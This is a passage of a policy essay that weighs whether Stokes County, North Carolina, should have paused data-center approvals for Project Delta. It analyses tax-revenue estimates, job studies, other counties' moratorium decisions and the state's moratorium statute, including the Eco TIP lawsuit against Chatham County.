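Opponents soon made a similar complaint in court. *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project* (Laissle, 2026) reported on November 13 that environmental advocates were challenging the approval, alleging that the commissioners failed to review research thoroughly before voting to rezone the land. The March lawsuit had included a broader version of the same claim.

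The allegation, if true, is particularly damaging to Cox's argument because she told residents that they could rely on the board to take its time. The plaintiffs say the board had the time and did not do the reading. North Carolina courts usually defer to elected boards on rezonings, so the plaintiffs may well lose even if the commissioners could have been more diligent. A moratorium would not have guaranteed diligence, but it would have required the county to publish a schedule of work, and residents could then have seen whether the work was done.

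On November 23, the commissioners approved a 15-year agreement for Project Delta. Residents had asked them to leave the decision to the incoming board, as Laissle reported in *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta* (2026). Waiting would probably have delayed the decision by a few weeks.

This seems to be the clearest test of whether the board would let anyone rush it, and the board did badly. A board that can always take more time could have taken a few more weeks over a commitment that will outlast several boards. There is a respectable case for going ahead, since the outgoing commissioners knew the project far better than their successors did and officials hold their powers until their terms end. But North Carolina lets counties sign development agreements that generally fix the applicable rules for their whole term. If this is one of them, any data center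 standards a future board writes might not apply to the county's largest data center.

The September vote came too late to affect the March primary, and commissioners whom voters had already rejected were still in office to decide on Project Delta. If a pause had left the decision to the new board, a vote against the project by Morris's successor could have been enough to defeat it, provided the remaining members voted as they did in January.

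Nobody can be sure that it would have gone that way, because new commissioners sometimes come to value the revenue too. Waiting for friendlier officials is also not a proper reason for a moratorium, which in North Carolina has to rest on a problem the county needs time to address. But the pause would have changed who voted, so it is wrong to argue that it would have added nothing.

### Other boards that refused a pause

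Commissioners in two counties, both called Lincoln, gave reasons close to Cox's.

In Lincoln County, South Dakota, Commissioner Joel Arends proposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, although the county had no particular project before it. He was reacting to nearby Sioux Falls, where the city council had rezoned land for one and residents then failed to collect enough signatures to force a public vote. Sioux Falls Simplified, a local news outlet, reported that Arends wanted the county to set its policy at the start and "not at second reading", which he thought was too late.

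Arends had a good point, and it applies to Stokes County. A vote on a specific project comes near the end of the process, after the developer has spent money on plans and commissioners have begun to think about how they could spend the tax revenue. The commissioners can still refuse the project, but refusing gets harder every month.

Three commissioners, Tiffani Landeen, Jim Schmidt and Betty Otten, disagreed with him. They said the county already had zoning regulations and limits on where a data center could operate. Landeen wanted to "guide growth, not halt it", and said nobody had shown an emergency, a lack of regulation or an imminent threat. Whether regulation was lacking is a fair question. Asking for an emergency is less fair, because Arends's proposal was meant to prepare the county before there was one. After about 45 minutes of testimony, mostly in favor of the moratorium, the commissioners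 rejected it and voted three to two to have the planning department study the existing rules. It was unclear when, or whether, the department would report back.

Aurora, Colorado, also rejected a moratorium, in late October. Some residents called out "shame", and one of them, Gary Zimmerman, told the council, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," while his neighbors cheered (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*).

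The commissioners in Lincoln County, Nebraska, discussed the issue more carefully before voting three to two on June 8 to reject a pause. Judy Clark, the county's planning and zoning administrator, had been researching data centers for about two years. Commissioner Chris Bruns asked her whether the county could already restrict water use, require a data center to generate power on site, set minimum distances from other buildings and keep industry apart from homes. Clark answered "correct" to each question, according to *Lincoln County Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium, Regulatory Review to Continue* (Peck, 2026).

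Bruns made the same argument as Cox, with better evidence. He supported his claim that the county had the powers it needed by going through them one by one with the official who would have to use them. The county also had zoning regulations and a comprehensive plan that already addressed data centers, and it had recently adopted special rules for areas with certain soils.

But a county can have the power to limit water use without having set a limit. Clark herself said that the county needed better regulations. Commissioner Kent Weems, who voted for the pause with Micaela Wuehler, was bothered that the existing regulations did not distinguish a small data center from what he called "the mega". A rule that treats both alike will probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

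Weems also worried about timing, because Nebraska's permitting law, LB663, limits how long a county can take to decide on an application. Clark called it a "shot clock" and said she hated it. If a developer applied before the new rules were ready, the county might have to decide under the old ones, despite what its commissioners had said about not being rushed. The case for a pause is therefore stronger in Lincoln County than it was in Stokes, because Lincoln County's commissioners cannot take as long as they like.

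Clark told the commissioners that if someone applied to build a data center the next day, the county could control it, and she guaranteed that she had no applications on her desk. Her staff had begun drafting changes to the rules and would continue however the board voted. The planning commission was due to meet the following evening to hear from the local power and water authorities.

The Nebraska refusal is easier to defend than the one in Stokes County because the staff were already doing the work that a pause is supposed to make time for, and no developer was waiting to file. Refusing was still somewhat risky, since a developer could have applied before Clark finished. A short moratorium would have protected the county in that case, and with no applications pending, it would have delayed nobody in June.

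## The argument that the county needs the tax revenue

In July, Sonya Cox told residents that a pause was unnecessary, but the commissioners who approved Project Delta in January had talked mainly about money. Their argument has four premises:

1. Stokes County cannot afford services it needs, including more deputies, a hospital, and water and sewer lines.
2. Project Delta would bring in $20 million to $40 million a year.
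3. The county has no other way to raise that much.
4. A delay might send the developer elsewhere.

People tend to conclude from these premises both that the county should approve the project and that it should not pause applications for six months. The second conclusion depends heavily on whether a delay would drive the developer away. A commissioner who badly wanted the revenue could have voted for the moratorium in July and for the project the following spring.

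### What the county wants to buy

Before the January vote, Cox said she wanted more than four deputies on the roads at a time, a new hospital, and water and sewer service throughout the county, Laissle reported. She was sometimes in tears, according to Skibell, and said she did not want the county to "die on the vine". She admitted she did not much want a data center, only the things its taxes could buy. Rick Morris said the county "desperately needs the revenue".

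The county's finances are tight but don't look desperate. Stokes County's *FY 2024-25 Recommended Budget* proposed a tax increase and still needed $4.2 million from reserves to balance. The outlook had improved by May 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Stokes County manager previews $78.1 million FY2027 operating plan and five-year forecast* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a commissioners' meeting. The plan held the tax rate steady, added six full-time jobs and replaced two ambulances. The forecast kept reserves above the county's 30 percent target for all five years, assuming the tax base grew by 3.1 percent a year. The summary lists a new elementary school and a $4.5 million emergency communications building as large future projects, but not a hospital.

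The county could probably carry on without Project Delta, but it could not easily buy what Cox wanted. That is a reasonable argument for finding more revenue, though it doesn't show how much the project would provide.

### The property value behind $40 million

At a meeting in January, Drew Nations, the chief executive of Engineered Land Solutions, estimated that the campus would generate $40 million a year in property taxes and said the current tax bill on the land was less than $8,000, Business North Carolina reported. Laissle's report of the same meeting gave a range of $20 million to $40 million. By September, Nations was saying it would be $40 million a year "at full build-out", meaning once the company had finished the whole campus.

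A county property tax bill is simple to calculate:

Annual tax = rate per $100 × taxable value ÷ 100

Stokes County's property tax rate for 2025-26 was 62.5 cents, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *North Carolina County Property Tax Rates for the Last Five Years* (2025). The rate had been 71 cents a year earlier, before the county reappraised its property. The county manager proposed a rate of 58.5 cents for 2026-27, which probably excludes a separate four-cent levy for education.

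Taxable property value equals the tax bill multiplied by 100 and divided by the rate, so a $20 million bill implies $3.2 billion of property and a $40 million bill implies $6.4 billion. In 2024-25, all the taxable property in Stokes County was worth about $5.1 billion and produced a countywide levy of $36.4 million, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue (2025). On the developer's higher estimate of $40 million, one company would pay more than all existing county taxpayers combined paid that year.

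| Annual tax | Taxable value needed | Share of 2024-25 tax base | Share of proposed 2026-27 general fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.25 million | $1 billion | 20% | 8% |
| $20 million | $3.2 billion | 62% | 26% |
| $40 million | $6.4 billion | 125% | 51% |

The tax base has grown since the 2025 reappraisal. At the new rate, the county would need about $5.8 billion of property to raise as much as the old levy, and it has probably been raising more. If the base is now around $6 billion, each extra cent on the rate brings in about $600,000.

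Cox and Morris seem to be right that the county has no other source for this money. Raising $20 million from existing taxpayers would add more than 30 cents to the property tax rate, or more than $600 a year on a $200,000 house, and no commissioner in Stokes County is going to propose that.

The county could put more deputies on the road without a data center, though residents might object to the tax increase. Keeping one more deputy on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for nights, weekends and leave, so going from four on duty to eight would mean hiring about twenty. If each cost $100,000 a year with a car and equipment, which is only a guess, the total would be $2 million a year. The county could raise that by adding three or four cents to the tax rate, or about $70 a year on the same house.

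The state could also make it harder for the county to raise property taxes. The North Carolina Housing Coalition's *Summary of Fiscal Impact of Levy Limit Sample* (2026) estimates that a cap on property tax increases, set at growth plus up to 2.5 percent for inflation, would have cut Stokes County's property tax revenue by nearly 10 percent in the most recent year. If the legislature adopted such a cap and counted new construction as growth, a data center would be one of the few ways left for the county to raise a lot of money. The estimate also suggests that the commissioners had recently raised a fair amount of new revenue from existing property.

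Nations also said in September that $40 million a year would make the county's teachers among the highest paid in North Carolina while cutting property taxes. Cox had already wanted the same revenue to pay for deputies, a hospital, and water and sewer lines. A tax cut would also shrink the data center's payment, because the county charges everyone the same rate. If commissioners lowered the rate from 62.5 cents to 50, a $40 million bill would fall to $32 million.

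### What happens as the equipment ages

Much of a data center's value is in its computers, which lose value quickly. North Carolina counties tax business equipment on its depreciated value, using schedules the state publishes, so the revenue depends on the machines' age as well as their cost.

Stafford County, Virginia, published a fiscal analysis of a typical $1 billion data center with $330 million in buildings and $670 million in equipment. If a company built one in Stokes County all at once, the buildings would bring in about $2.1 million in tax every year. The tax on the equipment would fall from $3.4 million in the first year to $0.8 million in the fourth, and stay there until the owner replaced the equipment. This estimate assumes that the county would tax the equipment at 80 percent of its cost in the first year, then at 60, 40 and 20 percent. The state's real schedules are more complex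 and also adjust for price changes, but the estimate gives a fair idea of the decline.

| Year | Equipment value as a share of cost | Tax on a $1 billion site | Tax on a $7 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $5.4 million | $37.9 million |
| 2 | 60% | $4.6 million | $32.0 million |
| 3 | 40% | $3.7 million | $26.2 million |
| 4 | 20% | $2.9 million | $20.3 million |
| 5 | 20% | $2.9 million | $20.3 million |

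Tax revenue from a $7 billion campus would start near the top of the developer's range and fall to the bottom within four years. Owners do replace old servers, and if a fifth of the equipment were replaced every year, the tax would settle at about $27 million. On these assumptions, a campus would have to cost about $10 billion to bring in $40 million every year.

The tax revenue depends partly on how the investment is split between buildings and equipment. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office examined a planned $10 billion project with a $4 billion facility and $6 billion of server equipment. With that split, a $7 billion campus in Stokes County would yield about $29 million a year. That would still be a large sum for the county, and well within the range that Laissle reported, but a county budget that assumed $40 million a year would fall about $11 million short.

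### One billion dollars or seven

The tax revenue depends far more on how much the developer builds than on depreciation. WHQR's *Report challenges tax revenue projections for Stokes County data center* (2026) described a study by Michael Hicks, an economist at Shenandoah University, who expected Project Delta to produce $20 million to $40 million over ten years, about as much as the developer was promising every year. Hicks assumed a $1 billion investment, while Engineered Land Solutions said the total could exceed $7 billion.

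The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented residents in the March lawsuit, paid for the study, so the arithmetic is worth checking. In the simplified example above, a $1 billion data center would pay about $34 million over ten years if the owner never replaced the equipment, and about $39 million if all of it were replaced once, after five years. Both totals are within Hicks's range, so his tax estimate is reasonable if his investment figure is right.

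The investment figure is harder to judge. Oladimeji (2026) quoted the project's website as promising a campus of "several hundred megawatts". The *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026) from NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, put the cost of a 400-megawatt campus at about $4 billion. The West Virginia project was to cost $10 billion for 600 megawatts of computing capacity. At those prices, $1 billion buys roughly 60 to 100 megawatts and $7 billion buys 420 to 700. So $7 billion is about what the advertised campus would cost, and Hicks was in effect predicting that the developer would build only a fraction of it.

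Hicks told a press conference that the full figure was "just not plausible" given what companies had built elsewhere. Nations replied that the report did not adequately explain why Project Delta would fall short of it. Both were forecasting, but Nations had the heavier burden of proof because he was asking the county to rezone nearly three square miles based on his forecast. In January, no tenant had committed to the campus. "It's fantasy money right now," resident Jayson Duncan told Laissle. A developer can prepare a site without a tenant, but is unlikely to fill $7 billion worth of buildings with servers before finding somebody to use them.

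Even a successful campus takes years to produce its full revenue and may bring in little at first. Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* explains that tax receipts grow as a company finishes each building and installs each batch of servers.

Virginia's success stories don't transfer easily to North Carolina, because Virginia localities can tax business equipment at a much higher rate than real estate. Cardinal News' *Data centers can bring high-paying jobs and millions in tax revenue* (2025) reported on a proposed $3.7 billion campus in Pittsylvania County whose developer forecast up to $100 million a year in tax revenue after 10 to 15 years of building. The same investment in Stokes County would yield only about $23 million a year at the 2025-26 rate, even before depreciation. *Olney Enterprise* noted a much lower projection in Virginia, about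 $900,000 a year in local revenue from Amazon's $550 million data center in Warrenton, although Warrenton is a town and the figure may leave out county taxes.

The most likely result for Project Delta may be somewhere between the two forecasts. A $3 billion campus, still enormous for a rural county, would pay roughly $12 million a year on the simplified assumptions, enough to cover many deputies but probably not a hospital as well.

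The project could still be worth approving if Hicks's estimate is right. Even $2 million a year is 250 times the current tax revenue from the land, and somebody who finds the noise, the generators and the risk to burial grounds tolerable might accept them for that amount. But Cox called the project a sacrifice, and how much a county should sacrifice depends a great deal on whether it gets $2 million or $40 million in return.

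### Jobs and the wider economy

Engineered Land Solutions also promised 250 to 500 jobs. The January petitioners said the developer had promised average pay of $100,000, in a county where Skibell put median annual income at around $46,000. The job estimate is high but not absurd for a full campus. Stafford County expected about 30 permanent jobs from its $1 billion example, a ratio that would give about 210 jobs for $7 billion, and the Pittsylvania developer forecast up to 240. If Hicks is right about the investment, a few dozen jobs are more likely.

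A data center can also create jobs off-site when its owner hires local contractors or its employees spend their wages nearby. At Lakeland's August 3 hearing, resident Ashley Bowers-McRander cited a new Georgia Tech study of these effects, LkldNow reported. The study, *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026), compares economic outcomes in counties before and after their first data center opened with outcomes in similar counties that had none.

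They found that, on average, employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years, wages by 1.1 percent and the number of business establishments by 1 percent. Over the longer term, the gains grew to about 3.5 percent for employment, 5 percent for wages and 4.7 percent for establishments. Household income rose by 1.9 percent and building permits by 16.1 percent.

But metropolitan counties got most of the benefit. Employment there rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent, while the effects on jobs and wages in less populous counties were negligible. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* says this is probably because cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, whereas a rural site has to bring many of them in from outside the county. Data centers also often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers. However,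 the researchers found a small drop in unemployment in nonmetropolitan counties and noted that local governments there may still gain tax revenue.

The rural results may not fully apply to Project Delta. Stokes County is rural by most people's standards, but the federal government includes it in the Winston-Salem metropolitan area. Winston-Salem and Greensboro have plenty of contractors, and many Stokes residents commute to both cities. The project could therefore create more work than the rural results suggest, with much of the new business going to firms in neighboring counties. Stokes residents would earn some of the wages, but their county could not tax the firms' offices.

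Other economists have also found gains. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found lasting increases in employment and business establishments, along with higher house prices and more water use. Electricity prices rose later. To separate the effect of data centers from other local changes, the paper used a shift-share design, which predicts how much an industry should grow in each county from wider trends and the county's characteristics. However, its data cover 1995 to 2020, before companies began building hyperscale campuses for AI in large numbers. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that the benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties.

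Companies choose their sites, which makes all these results harder to interpret. Host counties had been growing faster than others even before the data centers arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the data center. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, May 2026) compares each host county with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other counties that resembles the host county before the data center arrives. Using about 770 facilities, it estimates that a data center raised a county's private employment by 4 to 5 percent. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places where companies built data centers with places where they canceled 52 announced projects.

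Yue and Zeng estimated that electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, but only in places where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. Duke Energy serves many counties, so Project Delta's effect on rates would spread far beyond Stokes. The finding is probably more useful to Lakeland, which owns its utility.

Project Delta might bring Stokes County a modest number of good jobs and some extra business. Tax revenue is the better argument for the project, and the research on local employment does not contradict it.

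### What tax breaks could take back

North Carolina exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on equipment and electricity. The exemption affects what the public as a whole receives, though it does not directly reduce the $40 million estimate, which is for property tax. If a $7 billion campus bought $4.7 billion of equipment and all of it qualified, the exemption would be worth about $220 million at the state's general rate of 4.75 percent, and its value would grow each time the owner replaced the servers. Taxpayers across the state would bear most of that cost, while Stokes County would keep the property tax.

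Skibell reported in July that Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, had proposed phasing out all data center tax exemptions by 2032. Legislators were also considering a Republican-sponsored bill to regulate data centers more strictly. A phaseout could give Engineered Land Solutions a reason to hurry, because a tenant who bought servers before the deadline would save a lot of money. But if the campus takes a decade to build, tenants would buy much of their equipment after 2032 anyway.

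Local incentives would reduce the county's revenue. The *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC* quotes the developer as saying that "incentives may be requested later". The quotation is very short and comes from opponents, so it does not prove that the company planned to request any. North Carolina counties often give incentives as cash grants that return part of a company's property tax. A grant worth half the tax would reduce $40 million in revenue to $20 million, even though the advertised figure would still be $40 million. Before relying on the revenue, the commissioners needed to know whether the developer would ask for some of it back.

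### Whether six months would have lost the project

A commissioner who believed the developer's figures could reasonably worry about even a fairly small risk that a pause would drive the developer away. If the project were worth $27 million a year, a one-in-ten chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $2.7 million a year, more than the twenty extra deputies would cost.

Some evidence supports that worry. Skibell cites the tracking company Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition had disrupted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Yue and Zeng recount that Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium because she thought it would end a $550 million plan to turn a closed mill in the town of Jay into a data center. Mills supported a pause in principle, so her objection is harder to dismiss than a developer's. But because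 she vetoed the moratorium, we don't know whether the project would have survived it.

In Stokes County, five months passed between the voided approval and the second one. The developer faced a lawsuit and a hostile public during that time, but it stayed and reapplied. This suggests that a six-month pause, which would have been only slightly longer, might not have driven it away.

The comparison isn't perfect. During those five months, the company could prepare its application with some confidence that three commissioners would support it. After a moratorium, it would have known that at least one of the three had doubts. The most serious risk to the project was probably that the new commissioners would have made the decision. But if they had voted no, the county would have lost the project because its elected officials rejected it, not because the developer got tired of waiting.

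Nobody seems to have identified a deadline that the developer would have missed because of a six-month delay. In January, the project had no committed tenant who might have needed space by a certain date. A delay can make a developer lose its place in line for electricity, which might be a good reason to hurry, but the campus was going to run on generators at first. The site was also close to Duke's Belews Creek power plant and the infrastructure around it, an advantage that would be hard to find elsewhere.

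The construction schedule also left some time for a pause. Laissle reported in January that work would not begin for at least 18 months, or until July 2027 at the earliest. If a pause had ended in January 2027 and the county had then spent eight weeks reviewing the application, it would have decided in March. The developer would still have needed time for design and permits, so construction might have started a few months late.

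Engineered Land Solutions and two other developers withdrew a proposed data center in southeast Mecklenburg County in October 2025 after strong local opposition, according to Business North Carolina. That shows the company would leave if it expected to lose, but not that it would leave over a short wait. Guy LaLonde, a Lakeland commissioner who voted for his city's moratorium, thought a company that was serious about coming could wait while the city did its research. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay only three planned projects, which gives his view some support.

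Laissle (2026) reported in *Stokes County weighs 15-year agreement for controversial data center project* that the developer said November's 15-year agreement would benefit both sides, while environmental advocates argued that it would limit future oversight. Since the developer was willing to commit for 15 years, it could probably have waited six months to begin.

If a pause had set the whole project back by six months, the county would still have collected half a year's less tax by any date after full build-out. That is $10 million to $20 million on the developer's figures, or $1 million to $2 million on Hicks's. Hicks's report became public only about ten days before the September vote, and a pause would have given the county time to hire its own economist to find out which figures were more accurate. An independent estimate would almost certainly have cost far less than even the smaller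 tax figure.

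## The argument that a pause invites lawsuits in North Carolina

Officials sometimes refuse a moratorium because they are afraid that a developer will sue. No Stokes County commissioner seems to have given this reason on July 13. WHQR reported only Cox's view that a formal pause was unnecessary. But fear of a lawsuit stopped a moratorium in neighboring Forsyth County less than three months later, and commissioners in Chowan County debated it in November before adopting one. The argument has four premises:

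1. A moratorium holds back permits that a landowner may have a right to, so it gives the landowner a reason to sue.
2. State law puts so many conditions on a moratorium that the landowner has a good chance of winning.
3. Defending the case, and perhaps paying damages, would cost the county more than the pause is worth.
4. The county could protect itself more safely by changing its zoning rules.

Stokes County could have paused data centers in July 2026 with fairly little legal risk. The worry that a pause invites lawsuits is reasonable, since a judge has already sided with one North Carolina developer, but the argument's premises are true only in some counties.

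### The moratorium statute

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets local governments pause "any development approval required by law" except to buy time to write new rules for housing. Lovelady explains that a town can't pause apartment approvals to limit apartments, but a town without enough water and sewer capacity could probably pause all approvals, including those for homes. The housing exception doesn't protect data centers.

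The statute sets no maximum length for a pause, but a pause has to be reasonable given the problem that prompted it, and it can't last longer than the county needs to solve that problem. A court would have to compare the length of the pause with the work the county planned to do.

The notice a county must give depends on the length of the pause. For a pause of 60 days or less, the county must publish a notice at least seven days before a public hearing, unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. A longer pause requires the same notice as a zoning amendment, published in two successive weeks, the first time at least ten days before the hearing.

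The ordinance must include every required statement, from the description of the problem to the schedule of work, when the board adopts it. A county that leaves one out can't rely on adding it after somebody sues.

The statute exempts projects that have building permits or accepted applications for special use permits, and development on which somebody has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. It also exempts certain approved site plans and some subdivision plats. A developer whose complete application reached the county before the pause began may still have to wait, but can choose the old rules over the new ones when the county resumes work. Lawyers in the state call this "permit choice".

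Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it. The courts must hear the case quickly, and the county has to prove that it followed the required procedure. This supports the second premise, since a careless ordinance is easy to challenge. But the statute only lets a developer seek an order stopping the moratorium. A developer who wants damages must sue under another law and usually show that the county interfered with a right the developer already had. If no developer has such a right, the worst likely result is that the county loses the moratorium and pays legal fees.

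### What Stokes County could have adopted

The commissioners almost certainly could not have adopted a six-month moratorium on July 13, even if all five had wanted one. The planning board had recommended it only four days earlier, too late to publish notice even for a 60-day pause. A six-month moratorium required the county to advertise a hearing by about July 3, before the planning board had voted, and nothing suggests that it did. The county had already voided its January decisions because of faulty notice, and a moratorium adopted on July 13 would probably have had the same defect.

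This was a good reason not to adopt a pause that night, though nobody seems to have raised it. It didn't justify rejecting the idea, because the commissioners could have scheduled a hearing, put off the text amendments and adopted the moratorium around the end of July. It would then have run until late January 2027.

The ordinance would have had to describe a problem, and Ronnie Tilley, the planning board's chair, had already supplied most of that description by listing missing requirements on pollution testing, fire safety, water and generator fuel. The county would have been wise to leave out electricity supply, a much riskier subject than noise, setbacks or fire safety. In a lawsuit against Chatham County, the developer Eco TIP argues that a county cannot justify a pause by the need to regulate power, because that job belongs to the state's utilities commission. Durham County commissioner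 Larissa Williamson made a similar point about her own county's moratorium, saying the county had no enforcement powers over electrical usage, according to WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas that have paused data* (2026).

The board would also have had to name the alternatives to a pause and explain why they were not good enough. The obvious alternative was Cox's approach of taking applications as they came and negotiating conditions for each. The county could have answered that conditions on one project do not bind the next developer, and that the commissioners did not yet know what conditions to ask for. That answer might not have persuaded Cox, but a court would mainly check whether the board had considered the question.

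A six-month limit is easy to defend. A plausible schedule would have given staff two months for research and two for drafting, and left two for the planning board's review and a public hearing.

It is less clear which approvals the county could have paused. State law defines a "development approval" as an administrative or quasi-judicial decision. Staff make administrative decisions by applying written rules, and a board makes quasi-judicial ones by hearing evidence, much as a court does. A rezoning is a legislative decision, like passing an ordinance, so it falls outside the definition. Read strictly, the statute lets a county pause the permits that follow a rezoning but not the rezoning itself.

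Counties pause rezonings anyway. Chowan County's ordinance does so, according to *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers* (Layton, 2026). The legal risk seems small, since no landowner has a right to a rezoning and a developer who sued over a delay would have little to claim. The commissioners could also have simply agreed not to schedule a vote.

The pause's effect on Project Delta, though, depended on what it covered. Construction was not due to start until July 2027 at the earliest, so a pause on building permits until January would not have delayed it. To affect the project, the pause would have had to block the rezoning the commissioners approved in September or the 15-year agreement they approved in November. The state's definition expressly includes development agreements. If the November contract was one, a valid moratorium that covered such agreements would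 have kept the outgoing commissioners from signing it.

Engineered Land Solutions might have filed its application, as it did on July 20, while the county was still advertising the hearing, but that probably would not have exempted the project from a moratorium. The list of exemptions does not include applications for conditional rezoning, and permit choice applies to administrative and quasi-judicial permits. The company may have spent money after the January approval, but the county's own lawyers considered that approval void from the beginning, so the company could not easily claim that it had relied on a *valid* approval. A moratorium adopted in late July therefore probably could have bound Project Delta.

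### Eco TIP's lawsuit against Chatham County

On February 11, 2026, Chatham County's commissioners unanimously adopted a twelve-month moratorium on data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining. The county wrote in its *Data Center Moratorium* that it wanted time to study noise, pollution, water and energy before permitting any projects. Eco TIP, which owns an industrial site of more than 400 acres near Moncure, sued on April 23. It plans to build a data center of about 750 megawatts there that would include cryptocurrency mining.

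ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026) gives the company's account of the unusual events before the vote. Chatham had rezoned the land for heavy industry in 2018 to attract large employers. In late October 2025, Eco TIP asked the county to confirm that its zoning allowed a data center "by right", meaning without a vote on the project. The company needed the answer that day to keep its place in Duke Energy's queue for electricity. The county issued a written zoning interpretation within hours. The next day, after the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director wrote that the use was allowed by right.

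Less than three months later, at the January 20 meeting where the commissioners first discussed a moratorium in public, one of them asked about legal concerns. The county manager replied that there would be concerns only if "active applications or projects" existed, and that the county had none. The county attorney said someone could bring a challenge, but state law allowed moratoriums if the county followed the required steps. Neither mentioned Eco TIP. The company told the commissioners about its project at the February hearing and asked for an exemption, but they adopted the pause without discussing the request.

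Eco TIP's claims vary in strength. One concerns the ordinance's expiry clause, which ends the moratorium no later than February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]". Eco TIP reads this as a pause on new zoning rules, which the statute does not authorize. The words much more naturally mean that the pause ends once the county approves new rules.

The company has a better point about alternatives. The complaint quotes a single sentence from the ordinance: "The County has looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none." The statute requires the county to explain which alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate, and that sentence names none. Chatham's attorneys could point to what the commissioners heard at the hearing, but the explanation is supposed to be in the ordinance.

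The length was also open to challenge. The manager had first suggested six to eight months, but the commissioners settled on a year. Staff planned to spend four months on research and six to eight months on amending the rules, a process that Eco TIP says can take less than 90 days. Even so, a year isn't obviously unreasonable, since several of Chatham's neighbors chose about the same length and a county has other work to do.

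The case rests mainly on vested rights. Eco TIP says the October zoning interpretation immediately gave it a right to build under the existing rules, even without any spending, because nobody appealed within 30 days. It also says it spent more than $11.3 million in good-faith reliance on county and state permits for demolition, grading, stormwater, sewer and water lines. If a court accepted either argument, the project would be exempt from the moratorium.

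Most of the permits listed date from 2022 and 2023, when Eco TIP was clearing an old industrial plant to create a business park, and much of that work would have been useful for a factory. The county did not confirm in writing that the site could have a data center until the fall of 2025, and Duke finished its study of the project's power demand only the following January. So it is debatable how much of the $11.3 million the company spent because officials had approved a data center. That doubt does not apply to the zoning interpretation, which the county issued knowing it was for a data center.

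Eco TIP also relies on permit choice. At 3:09 p.m. on February 11, hours before the vote, it filed a site plan with a county commission that reviews the appearance of projects. This claim is weaker because the company itself says that the zoning ordinance didn't require the review and that the commission could not have denied the plan, which makes it hard to argue that the review amounted to a permit. However, county staff had told the company to file the plan.

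A dispute over a pause can become expensive. Eco TIP asked the court to declare the moratorium void, exempt its project, and award damages for violating its constitutional right to due process. It requested more than $25,000, but that is standard wording in the state's courts, not an estimate of the loss, which a jury would decide. The company also requested its legal fees. North Carolina courts must award fees against a county that violates a clear limit on its authority or ignores permit choice, so a county that loses on either ground may have to pay both sides' lawyers.

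Chatham had not responded in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) appeared in May. Its only known answer on the exemption was a short letter in March, which said the planning department had reviewed the company's evidence and decided the project was not exempt. The letter gave no reason for the decision.

By mid-September, a state judge had ruled for the developer. The headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes an exemption, but its summary describes the judge as having "rejected" the moratorium. An exemption, which would leave the pause in force for everyone else, seems more likely. WFAE's list of moratoriums in the area still showed Chatham's as running until February 2027, and that list was apparently updated after the ruling, since it includes a six-month Raleigh pause that must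 have begun around October.

If the judge only exempted Eco TIP, the ruling shows that ignoring vested rights is legally risky, but not that twelve-month pauses are illegal. Chatham could have avoided much of the dispute by recognizing the exemption in February and pausing everyone else. That would have upset residents who wanted to stop a 750-megawatt project, but the moratorium apparently didn't stop it anyway.

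The Stokes County developer had far less to sue over:

| | Eco TIP, Chatham County, February 2026 | Engineered Land Solutions, Stokes County, July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the zoning already allow a data center on the site? | Yes, by the county's written interpretation | No |
| Valid approvals | Zoning interpretation, plus permits for site work | None known; the January rezoning was void |
| Claimed spending in reliance on approvals | More than $11.3 million | None known |
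| Pending application | Site plan, filed the same day | None |

### Forsyth County and Sanford

Forsyth County Commissioner Dan Besse proposed a 180-day pause on large data centers in the fall of 2026, about two months after the county turned down Project Iron Spur. Besse said the proposal lacked the support to go to a public hearing (Montgomery, *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse's draft details proposed safeguards*, 2026). It failed after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*, 2026).

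The attorney had reason to be careful. County staff had found that Forsyth already allowed data centers by right in many nonresidential districts (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*). Landowners there were in a position similar to Eco TIP's before it received its zoning interpretation. The Chatham ruling was at most a few weeks old, and a developer who had quietly begun work on one of those sites might have had a good case.

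But the same fact makes a pause more useful in Forsyth than in Stokes. Project Iron Spur needed a rezoning, so the commissioners could vote it down. A developer who buys land in one of the districts that already allow data centers may never need their vote, so the legal risk of a moratorium was highest where the county had the least control without one.

The board could have reduced the risk by writing a 180-day ordinance with careful written statements and a clear exemption for anyone with vested rights. That would have given a developer much less to challenge than Chatham's ordinance did. The board could also have used a public hearing to find out whether any such developer existed. The hearing would have required one evening and two newspaper notices, and Forsyth could still have decided against the pause afterward.

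Laissle (2026) reported in April that Rural Hall's mayor, Terry Bennett, told residents the town had no legal authority to adopt a moratorium because it had no zoning ordinance of its own. That left the county to decide on approval.

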